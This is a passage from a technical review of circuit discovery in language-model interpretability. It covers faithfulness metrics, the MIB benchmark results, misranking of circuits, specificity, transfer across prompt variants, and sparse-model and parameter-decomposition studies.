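Here m is the logit difference between the right answer to the original prompt and the right answer to the counterfactual. N is the full network, C is the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. Suppose the full model scores m(N) = 3. With every edge carrying counterfactual information, the model prefers the counterfactual's answer just as strongly, so m(∅) = −3. A circuit that scores m(C) = 2.4 then has a faithfulness of (2.4 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.9. The percentage of performance retained, which Wang and colleagues reported for their circuit, would instead be 2.4 / 3, or 80%. Faithfulness can exceed 1. If the circuit leaves out heads that oppose the answer and scores 3.6, its faithfulness is 1.1. Geng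 and colleagues found that the worse of two circuits can also have the higher faithfulness.

A single faithfulness score depends on how many edges the researcher decides to keep. Mueller and colleagues therefore compute it for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plot it against k, the proportion of edges kept. They take two areas from this curve:

- **Integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR)** = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk from 0 to 1, the area under the curve. Higher is better.
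- **Integrated circuit–model distance (CMD)** = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk from 0 to 1, the area between the curve and 1. Zero is best.

CPR rewards methods that find the components that help with the task. CMD rewards methods whose circuits reproduce the model's behavior, including the effects of components that hurt performance. If a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.5 with up to half of the edges and 1 with more, its CPR is 1.25 and its CMD is 0.25. If the faithfulness in the first half were 0.5 instead, the CPR would drop to 0.75 but the CMD would still be 0.25.

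CPR and CMD both give equal weight to every circuit size, from none of the model's edges to all of them. Hanna and colleagues wanted circuits with 1–2% of the edges, because larger ones are hard to interpret, but such sizes are only a small part of that range. A method can therefore get a good CPR or CMD and still do badly at the sizes people want to interpret.

### Which methods do best?

MIB tests the methods on four tasks: the two-name sentences, addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 and a small model with a built-in circuit for the two-name task. MIB gives every method the same counterfactuals and keeps part of the test data private. The comparison did not include ACDC or RelP, and its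 learned-mask method was uniform gradient sampling (UGS), a relative of Edge Pruning.

The table gives CMD for some of the combinations, so lower is better. A dash means that there is no result.

| Method | Two names, GPT-2 | Two names, Qwen | Colours, Qwen | Arithmetic, Llama | Hard science, Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Patching every edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – |
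| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, mixing embeddings | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, mixing activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| EAP-IG on whole components | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Learned masks (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | – |

EAP-IG with mixed embeddings had the best average scores on both CMD and CPR. Its lead on CMD is small, and plain EAP beat it on the hard science questions. Choosing edges worked much better than choosing whole components, presumably because keeping a component also keeps all its outgoing edges, including the useless ones.

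The weak result for patching every edge on Qwen is surprising, because this method measures exactly what EAP only estimates. Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations. The method is so slow that they ran it on fewer prompts, and even an exact measurement of one edge is a poor guide to what happens when thousands are missing at once. The second explanation applies to EAP as well, and UGS, which does consider many edges together, did not come first either.

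*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, November 2025) reports on a competition built on MIB, in which three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. Philipp Mondorf's team averaged the scores of EAP, both kinds of EAP-IG and a version of Edge Pruning that started from EAP-IG's scores. This mixture had the highest CPR on the two-name task in GPT-2, at 2.43 compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG alone. This means its circuits had an average faithfulness of 2.43 over all sizes, so they gave the right name a much larger lead over the other name than GPT-2 does. CMD is the better measure for understanding how GPT-2 arrives at its actual answer, and on CMD the mixture and EAP-IG tied at 0.03.

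Yaniv Nikankin's team kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how to pick edges from them. The team dropped edges that help on one sample of prompts but hurt on another, and reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges that help. Its CMD matched or beat the best baseline on the two-name task in GPT-2 and Qwen, but on the colour questions in Llama it was 0.45, far worse than the 0.09 of plain EAP. The third team, led by Nicolò Brunello, scored entire paths from input to output, which did well on the two-name task in GPT-2 (0.02) but badly in Qwen (0.57). Arad and colleagues conclude that no method clearly won. The competition did not compare running times, and the teams left many combinations of model and task untested.

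### Looking for variables inside activations

A circuit consists of whole heads, blocks and edges, although a single activation can carry several pieces of information. MIB's second track concerns where inside an activation a model stores a particular quantity, or causal variable. For the colour questions, Mueller and colleagues suppose that the model first determines the right answer's position in the list and then looks up the letter there. To test where the model stores this position, they take a question whose right answer is fourth and a counterfactual whose right answer is second, with different letters, then patch only the proposed location from the counterfactual into the original. If that location holds the position and nothing else, the model should output the second letter of the original list.

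The benchmark compares several ways of dividing an activation into candidate locations. The simplest uses the activation's individual entries, which Mueller and colleagues call neurons. Another uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers often hope these features match meaningful concepts better than neurons do. In both cases, the choice of which neurons or features to patch is learned. A third method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns new directions in the activation specifically for the variable in question.

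DAS did best overall, as expected, since it is the only method that builds its features for the variable. Sparse-autoencoder features did no better than neurons. On the easier science questions in Gemma-2, patching the answer's position had the expected effect in 76% of cases with DAS, 63% with neurons and 54% with autoencoder features, averaged over layers. In Llama the figures were 74%, 69% and 55%. The autoencoders were public ones trained on general text, not for any particular variable, so better autoencoders might still do better. On addition problems, none of the methods convincingly located the carried 1. The models may not use one, or they may store it in a form that these methods cannot isolate.

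One team entered this track of the BlackboxNLP competition, with two extensions of DAS that add nonlinear functions during training. Each raised Llama's score from 58% to 70% when the variable was the country a city belongs to. Arad and colleagues call for further checks before treating this gain as better localisation, because a sufficiently flexible method can learn to compute a variable that the model never uses.

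## How far can a located circuit be trusted as an explanation?

Researchers usually judge a circuit, and choose between rival circuits, by its faithfulness. Several studies from 2026 found that a good faithfulness score guarantees less than the word suggests. A wrong circuit does limited harm if researchers only use it to describe GPT-2 Small. The mistake matters more when someone deletes or retrains the circuit's weights, because it can then change the model's behaviour on text that nobody tested.

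### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They computed two numbers for each circuit S, on separate sets of 100 prompts:

- **Faithfulness, F(S):** the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's, with a minus sign so that higher is better.
- **Behavioural match, Q(S):** the percentage of prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the full model, right or wrong. (For Greater-Than, any valid year counts.)

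Misranking occurs when a worse circuit, W, has higher faithfulness than a better circuit, B; that is, Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B). A researcher who chooses by faithfulness will pick W.

To get realistic pairs, Geng and colleagues ran four search methods 30 times each on the two-name, Greater-Than and Docstring tasks, and on a fourth task in which GPT-2 Small completes an acronym. The table shows the percentage of pairs that faithfulness misranked, with the average loss of Q in those pairs in brackets. The columns differ in how they ablated the rest of the model when computing F, but they always used resampling for Q.

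| Search method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8 points) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP (a learned mask) | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

The rates in the resampling column, 13.2% to 24.4%, are high, but the losses are small. Each Q comes from 100 prompts with three sets of replacement activations, so on most of these tasks one answer changes Q by a third of a point. The average losses in that column are about three to six answers out of 300, and many of these pairs would probably reverse order on another 100 prompts. Mean and zero ablation did worse. With mean ablation, choosing between two EAP-IG circuits by faithfulness was barely better than choosing at random.

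Geng and colleagues point to a problem they call context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit gives the heads inside it inputs that they would not receive in the intact model. A circuit can then score well because it happens to work with those altered inputs.

To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the wrong ranking held on both sets of prompts and caused a loss of at least half a point. They restored the intact model's signals on some of the excluded connections, trying up to 50 random selections for each pair. In 96 pairs, at least one selection reversed the wrong ranking and did so again on new prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections, typically those leading into a single component, was enough. This is good evidence that small changes of context can decide which circuit ranks higher. It doesn't establish that the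 restored context is the right one, because the restored signals may give a circuit information that it could not compute itself.

The design is also circular, as Geng and colleagues partly acknowledge. Q comes from a circuit that runs on replaced signals too, so "behaviourally worse" means worse under resampling. A researcher who trusted mean ablation could reverse the experiment and conclude that resampling misranks circuits. In the resampling column, distortion affects both F and Q, so it can't be the only reason they disagree. Another reason is that KL divergence covers all the predictions, while Q depends only on the top answer, which a tiny shift can change when two names are nearly tied. Running a circuit on its own requires putting something in place of the rest of the model, so there is no undistorted measurement to settle the matter.

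The larger problem for anyone who wants to delete a circuit is that faithfulness only describes how the circuit runs on its own. They also need to test how the rest of the model runs once the circuit is removed.

Defenders of faithfulness can reply that a careful researcher would use several kinds of ablation. Doing so would catch some of the worst cases. When Geng and colleagues made rival Greater-Than circuits by swapping edges in and out of the published one, faithfulness misranked 4.4% of pairs under resampling and 53.4% under zero ablation, where the average loss was 25.5 points. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks every activation that inputs within a set distance of the original could produce, rather than a few replacement values, and accepts a circuit only if none of them changes the output by more than a given tolerance. The guarantee covers only inputs within that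 distance.

A circuit can also get an alarming faithfulness score when it differs only slightly from the full model. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, looked at circuits whose faithfulness was good on average but very poor on particular sentences. For one sentence, the distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.27 for a circuit with 31 edges and about 80 for a larger one. When the full model's output hardly changes between the original sentence and the counterfactual, the denominator of the faithfulness formula is close to zero, so a small gap between circuit and model produces an enormous score.

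### A circuit that is right when the model is wrong

The published two-name circuit has a Q of 99%, but GPT-2 Small itself gives the right name about that often. A circuit that always gave the right name would therefore match the model about as well and explain none of its mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by scoring the model's right and wrong answers separately. With mean ablation, the published circuit reproduced 99.5% of the right answers and 15.2% of the wrong ones. The best of three automatically found circuits on wrong answers, an EAP-IG circuit with 6,498 edges, reproduced 41.7% of them.

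Circuits may reproduce a model's errors less often than its right answers because errors tend to be close calls, which any small disturbance can flip. For Llama-3.1 on hard science questions, this seems to explain the whole difference. A circuit with 2% of the edges reproduced 80% of the model's right answers and 55% of its errors, but only 47% of the right answers that were as close as the errors. On the two-name task, the difference remained after the same adjustment for closeness.

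Zhang and colleagues then searched for what the published circuit lacked. They added 63 combinations of a head and a token position, and tested the extended circuit on 26,000 new sentences, of which GPT-2 Small got 225 wrong. The original circuit reproduced 32 of these errors (14.2%) and the extended one reproduced 169 (75.1%). On the sentences GPT-2 Small got right, agreement with the model fell by 0.41 percentage points, or about 106 sentences. Overall agreement therefore hardly changed, so an average score would not have revealed the missing parts.

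In one of the recovered errors, the added heads change the queries of the S-inhibition heads and name movers, and the model predicts "Courtney" instead of "Sara". A developer who tried to correct such mistakes by retraining only the 26 published heads would miss part of their cause. But reproducing errors is not enough to prove a circuit right. In a related experiment with ACDC circuits, shifting the logits towards the repeated name reproduced at least as many errors as replacing the ablated parts with activations from sentences that the model gets wrong.

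### Parts that every task needs

A circuit can reproduce a behaviour well and still consist largely of machinery that the model uses for everything. Li and Subramani tested for this on six tasks: two-name sentences, addition, true-or-false logic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and easy and hard science questions. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the 10% of components with the highest scores. The task's circuit consists of the components that appeared for at least half of the examples. They then computed

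reuse = average share of one example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit

specificity gap = accuracy lost on a task when its own circuit is removed − average accuracy lost on it when another task's circuit is removed

High reuse means a circuit is consistent across examples. A specificity gap near zero means that removing the circuit for colour questions, for example, hurts addition about as much as removing the addition circuit. Li and Subramani repeated the whole analysis with single MLP neurons as the units.

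| Units | Scoring method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The first row follows partly from arithmetic. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks, and its EAP-IG circuits consist almost entirely of MLP blocks. An example's circuit has about 23 components. If 21 of them are MLP blocks, two such circuits must share at least 16 of these blocks, even if the tasks are very different. This overlap is bound to make the circuits look both consistent and unspecific. Removing most of a model's MLP blocks would presumably also ruin its answers to almost any question.

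Li and Subramani found only one clear case of specificity, which was addition. When they removed the components that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25% on average. For each of the remaining tasks, removing the components exclusive to its circuit hurt other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

Removing a task's neurons mainly harms that task, except on the two-name task, where it changes nothing, perhaps because that task relies mostly on attention heads. But the neurons that recur across a task's examples are only a small part of those used in any one example, and almost no neuron appears in at least 85% of the examples.

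Deleting or retraining a circuit of whole components therefore risks harming unrelated abilities. Li and Subramani draw this conclusion for editing methods that change entire weight matrices, and they consider their results less relevant to methods that adjust one direction within an activation. A circuit of neurons is a safer target, but many of the neurons that matter for a new example will lie outside it.

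The choice of ablation does not account for these findings. Replacing zero ablation with mean ablation raised the gaps for whole components only to 1.6 and 6.9 points. In Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoder features, another kind of fine unit, were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

Edges look more promising. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026), a circuit with 5% of Llama-3.1-8B's edges had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition, the task it was found on, and −0.17 on entity binding, where the model has to recall which object is in which box. The entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. This experiment tests whether each circuit is sufficient for the other task, but not what else removing it would break.

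Another objection is that a good explanation need not be specific. If a model really uses the same MLP blocks for addition and for science questions, a correct account of addition has to include them. On this view, circuits of whole components can still be good explanations, even though they are poor targets for removal.

### Different circuits, perhaps the same computation

In Li and Subramani's experiments, the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 (shared components as a fraction of all the components in either circuit), compared with 0.23 between EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task. The settings of a single method can matter as much. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that, for Greater-Than in a Llama model, changing how EAP-IG combines scores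 and what it uses as a replacement activation reduced the overlap with the median circuit to 0.086.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for circuits that differ as much as possible. They learned a mask over GPT-2's edges for the two-name task, then a second mask with a penalty for reusing edges from the first. The resulting circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share only 96. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. With every other edge set to zero, each circuit scored the right name above the other every time.

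Chen and colleagues conclude that a model contains many mechanisms for one task and that none of them is the definitive one. Another reading is that a flexible search can assemble routes that the intact model hardly uses, especially when everything else is set to zero. Chen and colleagues also found a circuit with just three edges, which seems too few to explain how GPT-2 normally picks a name, given the chain of heads that Wang and colleagues traced from "went" to the final "to".

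When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit and kept the rest of the model, accuracy dropped to 46%, about the level of guessing. The second circuit could in principle have kept the behaviour going, since 1,193 of its 1,289 edges were still there, but those edges evidently work differently when the rest of the model is running. The researchers had trained the masks partly to cause this drop, so removing a circuit found in another way may disable the behaviour less thoroughly. It is also unclear how easily further training could put the remaining edges to use.

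Low overlap also has a more reassuring explanation, which Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) call phantom specialization in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They studied a copying task in which the model sees a sequence of unrelated words, later sees its beginning again, and must supply the next word. They made four versions, each using words from a different frequency band in the training text, plus a mixed version, and ran ACDC three times on each in five Pythia models. The 75 circuits looked specialised by word frequency, and those for rare words were larger. But circuits found on rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most frequency bands were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

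A negative result like this is only convincing if the test could have found a difference. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Direct ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and in those models the same procedure did detect different mechanisms. Makou and colleagues recommend testing whether each circuit works under the other's conditions instead of counting shared edges. They also recommend repeating the search and keeping only the edges that appear in most runs.

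Researchers often make the simpler error of testing a circuit with every outgoing edge of its components, including edges that the search rejected. In the same study, this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over testing only the selected edges. A published diagram may therefore show far fewer connections than the circuit that produced the reported accuracy.

### From one wording to another

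Rai and colleagues ran the kind of transfer test that Makou and colleagues recommend, but on different versions of a task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example with three people instead of two, with a passive sentence instead of an active one, or with letters in place of names. They ran EAP-IG on each variant and kept 5% of the edges. For a circuit from variant i tested on variant j, they computed

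shortfall = faithfulness of j's own circuit on j − faithfulness of i's circuit on j

A transfer counted as failed if the shortfall was larger than the variation expected from the choice of test prompts. The table counts pairs of variants in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
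| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transferred both ways. The total mostly reflects entity binding, which supplied 101 of the pairs. A failed transfer can be a small but detectable shortfall, though some shortfalls were large. In Qwen, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The seven pairs that failed both ways are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. When transfer works in only one direction, one mechanism may contain the other. In Llama, a circuit from a group of three-number additions also worked on two-number additions, but the two-number circuit did not work on the three-number additions.

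The number of shared edges would not have predicted these results well. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways.

Mixing variants in the search does not solve the problem, because you can't tell from the score whether a circuit combines two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues ran EAP-IG on an equal mixture of addition and entity-binding examples, after finding that the circuit for each task failed on the other. The search produced a single circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Of its edges, 15% had appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 28% in both. If the examples of a supposedly single task also used two mechanisms, the search would likewise return one circuit with a good score.

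Wu and colleagues also found that GPT-2 Small's circuits for subject-verb agreement fall into two groups according to the sentence template, and that the groups share almost no edges. This split alone might be phantom specialization, but they also describe a case where patching a circuit from one sentence into another to encourage plural verbs shifted the model towards singular ones. An intervention developed on one set of templates can therefore fail on a new phrasing, or even have the opposite effect.

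Researchers usually defend a circuit by narrowing the claim, for example by reporting a circuit for two-person sentences built on the templates tested instead of "the circuit for indirect object identification". *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) suggests limiting such claims by prompt format. It traces a separate circuit for each two-name prompt and finds that the circuits cluster by format, including the order of the names. When the recipient is named second, as Mary is in "John and Mary", several heads mark that name as the second item of a pair.

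Rai and colleagues tried to find such groups automatically by clustering examples with similar edge scores before searching for circuits. For the seven pairs of variants whose circuits did not transfer in either direction, the clusters separated the two variants almost perfectly. In four of the seven, the clusters' circuits also divided cleanly by variant, compared with two when the examples were split at random. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random splitting.

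*Certified Circuits* (2026) repeats the circuit search on many random subsets of the dataset and keeps only the components that provably stay in the circuit under any sufficiently small edit to the examples. This protects against results that depend on which examples happened to be sampled, but the guarantee doesn't cover prompts worded very differently from the originals. Stability also doesn't show that a component is specific to the task, since the MLP blocks that every task needs are among the most stable parts of a circuit.

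A claim limited to stated templates can be a good explanation, but it is less useful for removing a behaviour, because users choose their own wording. Ideally, a model would handle every phrasing with the same circuit, and Wu and colleagues tested whether training with very few nonzero weights produces such a model. As the weights became sparser, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks, by a similar amount in one comparison. The extra overlap may therefore only mean that each part of the model was used for more tasks.

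## How does a circuit for one task compare with an account of the whole model?

The closest thing to a complete account of a transformer describes a model that does only one task. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where sums start again from 0 at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, so researchers can run the model on every one.

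### Addition on a circle

Nanda and colleagues worked out that the model adds numbers by combining rotations, much as one adds hours on a clock face. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The computation has three steps:

1. The embedding turns each input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), a point on a circle.
2. The attention heads and MLP block combine the two inputs, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching identity for the sine.
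3. The output matrix gives each possible answer c a logit proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer.

The model does this for five values of k at once (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the results. With only one value, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. For example, with k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.9985, compared with 1 for the right answer. With all five values weighted equally, that wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the right answer scores 5.

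Nanda and colleagues checked this account in several ways. They found that the embeddings and the weights leading to the logits consist mostly of waves at these five frequencies, and that most MLP neurons compute products of waves at a single frequency. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the others slightly improved it. A few neurons fit the description poorly, so even this account is approximate.

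### Why nobody has done this for language

The modular addition study had three advantages that studies of language models lack. The researchers could test every input, they could look for a known mathematical structure, and the model had no other task that used the same weights.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) show in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* how hard the last problem is, even with one layer. Their model has 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They replaced its MLP block with a transcoder, a separate network that imitates the block using features that are easier to interpret than neurons. They then multiplied the matrices between each pair of units to calculate how strongly every token, position and feature directly affects every other unit it can reach. This gave about 331 million connections, which they call virtual weights.

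Many of these connections are side effects of compression. All 4,096 tokens share a residual stream of only 256 numbers, so a useful connection between two tokens also creates unwanted ones. For example, the largest direct connection from the token "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Other parts of the model usually outweigh this connection, and when they don't, it only makes the predictions worse.

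When Turner and colleagues removed the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output, the loss rose by about 0.01 nats. (The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the actual next token, measured here in nats.) Removing 85% raised the loss by under 0.1 nats but still left about 50 million connections. A random sample suggested that 2.4% of all the connections would preserve 90% of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million connections, more than the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues suspect that a sparser account exists but would need units other than tokens and transcoder features.

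### Training with nearly all the weights at zero

Leo Gao, whose essay argues for pursuing full understanding, has also tried training models that are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. A neuron with few connections cannot easily take part in many unrelated computations.

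They then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. A learned mask selected the nodes, which are much smaller than those in earlier circuits: a single neuron, one entry in a query, key or value, or one number that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. They replaced the activation of every excluded node with its mean over the training text. They searched for the smallest circuit with a task loss of at most 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%.

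In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. After `print("hello`, the right continuation is `")`. The circuit works as follows:

1. At the opening `("`, two neurons in the first MLP block respond. One detects quotation marks of either kind. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the final position attends to the opening mark.
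3. The head uses the second neuron's signal as its value and copies it to the final position, where it raises the logit for the matching mark.

The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its two neurons and the parts of the attention head have 41 connections in total, so Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could have understood this mechanism without first choosing the task.

Another circuit decides whether a Python list should end in `]` or `]]`. One attention head detects open brackets and averages the signal over all the tokens so far. A second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. This average is an unreliable count, because two brackets in 20 tokens give the same average as one bracket in 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists properly, and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment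 would make it end a flat list with `]]`. Both predictions were right for the unpruned model. Long nested lists also caused errors in dense models (ordinary models, with few zero weights) of similar ability.

For sparse and dense models that predict Python equally well, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given task loss. Removing only a circuit's nodes from a sparse model severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

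Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because current chips are built to multiply full matrices. Making a model sparser without enlarging it makes it worse at predicting code. Larger sparse models have a better balance of ability and circuit size, but Gao and colleagues could not keep circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also trained "bridges" that translate between the activations of a sparse model and a dense one. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. These experiments covered only two tasks in one small dense model.

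### Can a readable circuit be wrong?

Turner and colleagues mention a replication in which some circuits from sparse models were small and readable but unfaithful. On two of its three English tasks, sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one. On the third, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

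One experiment tested whether pruning could find a circuit for a task the model does not perform. The original task was to continue a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name. The altered task made "is" the correct word after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The original task needed only about 10 nodes, so the larger size is some sign of a problem, but a researcher who had only the 30-node circuit could easily have mistaken it for a real mechanism.

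Circuits for real tasks also worked differently from the full model. In the full model, an attention head located the name by attending strongly to it. In the pruned circuit, the same head spread its attention evenly over the sentence and worked only because the remaining value signals were nearly zero everywhere except at the name. Another node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned circuit but not in the full model.

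The clearest failure involved sentences about two people, where the model must choose "him" or "her" to match the first. The training examples always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that does not match the second name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those produced circuits that used this shortcut. These circuits were almost always wrong when both people had the same gender, whereas the full model gave the right pronoun a probability of 81%.

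This replication used zero ablation, while Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. Mean ablation might give more faithful circuits, but in the replication it gave much larger ones, with about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. The results are evidence against the pruning method, but they don't show whether sparse training itself makes models easier to understand.

Gao and colleagues had already conceded that mean ablation is an imperfect test and that their circuits would fail a stricter test based on resampling. They argued that unrealistic activations should harm a circuit's performance far more often than improve it. That may be true of a typical circuit, but a search for high-scoring circuits can find the exceptions. The bracket circuit has better support than most because predictions based on it held in unpruned models.

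### Describing single weights

Researchers can also start with a part of a model, rather than a task, and study what it does across all kinds of text. For example, researchers have described head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small as a head that suppresses copying. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to do this automatically for single weights in MLP blocks.

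They set a weight to zero, found the places in a large body of text where the predictions changed most, and showed those places to a language model. It wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters. For one weight, the winning function checks whether the current token is "import" or "from". To score a function, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only in some places:

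- **Recovery:** the share of the lost performance that returns when the weight is restored only where the function says it matters.
- **Inverse:** the share that returns when it is restored everywhere else.
- **Score:** the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse.

A function with a recovery of 0.9 and an inverse of 0.2 scores 0.8. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim counted a weight as interpretable if its best function scored at least 0.75 and applied to at most half of the text. The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed on new text. The stricter test required a reliably high average over ten samples.

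| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse, Python code (from Gao and colleagues) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract reports 12 to 31% for sparse models, which is higher than the stricter test supports. Sparse models still did better with every language model and threshold tried, and about a quarter of their most influential weights passed the stricter test.

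A passing score shows when a weight matters, but not what it computes. Most of the functions only look up the current token or check its neighbours, so weights that respond to meaning or distant context would fail even if their role were simple.

### Splitting up a dense model's weights

Single weights in a dense model may simply be the wrong units. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, looked for better ones in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their method, developed at the interpretability company Goodfire, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

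W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + remainder

Each piece, or subcomponent, responds to one direction v in its input and writes in one direction u. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, from 0 to 1. The researchers then reduce the unimportant subcomponents by varying amounts, and the model's predictions should hardly change, whatever combination of amounts they use.

The last requirement prevents a common error, classing parts as irrelevant when their effects cancel. Suppose one part raises the logit for "her" by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that removes all the "unimportant" parts together would miss them both. Removing only one would change the logit by 3 and reveal the mistake. During training, Braun and colleagues therefore removed some combinations of parts chosen at random and others optimised to do as much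 damage as possible.

About 10,000 subcomponents were in use, and an average of 205 were needed at each token. Many seemed to have a clear role, and those in the attention layers often spanned several heads. Keeping only the important ones raised the loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, about the same as the model's loss after a tenth of its training. A longer search than the one used in training still found combinations that broke the model, although Braun and colleagues doubt that complete resistance would be desirable.

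The example sentence begins "The princess lost", and the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word. An ordinary search found six subcomponents that were enough to predict it. Four carry information that the princess is female, and the other two use the verb "lost" to predict a pronoun. With only these six, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895. But when the researchers put back the worst possible mixture of the supposedly irrelevant parts, it fell below 0.0005. The six subcomponents promote "her" but do not suppress everything that would promote other words.

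A search for a circuit that could withstand such mixtures kept 150 subcomponents, and the worst mixture then lowered the probability only to 0.443. Braun and colleagues did not try to understand all 150. They expect the same problem wherever researchers find circuits by masking without testing bad combinations. That would include many circuits in ordinary dense models whose faithfulness scores later proved unreliable.

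### Do neurons have one main job?

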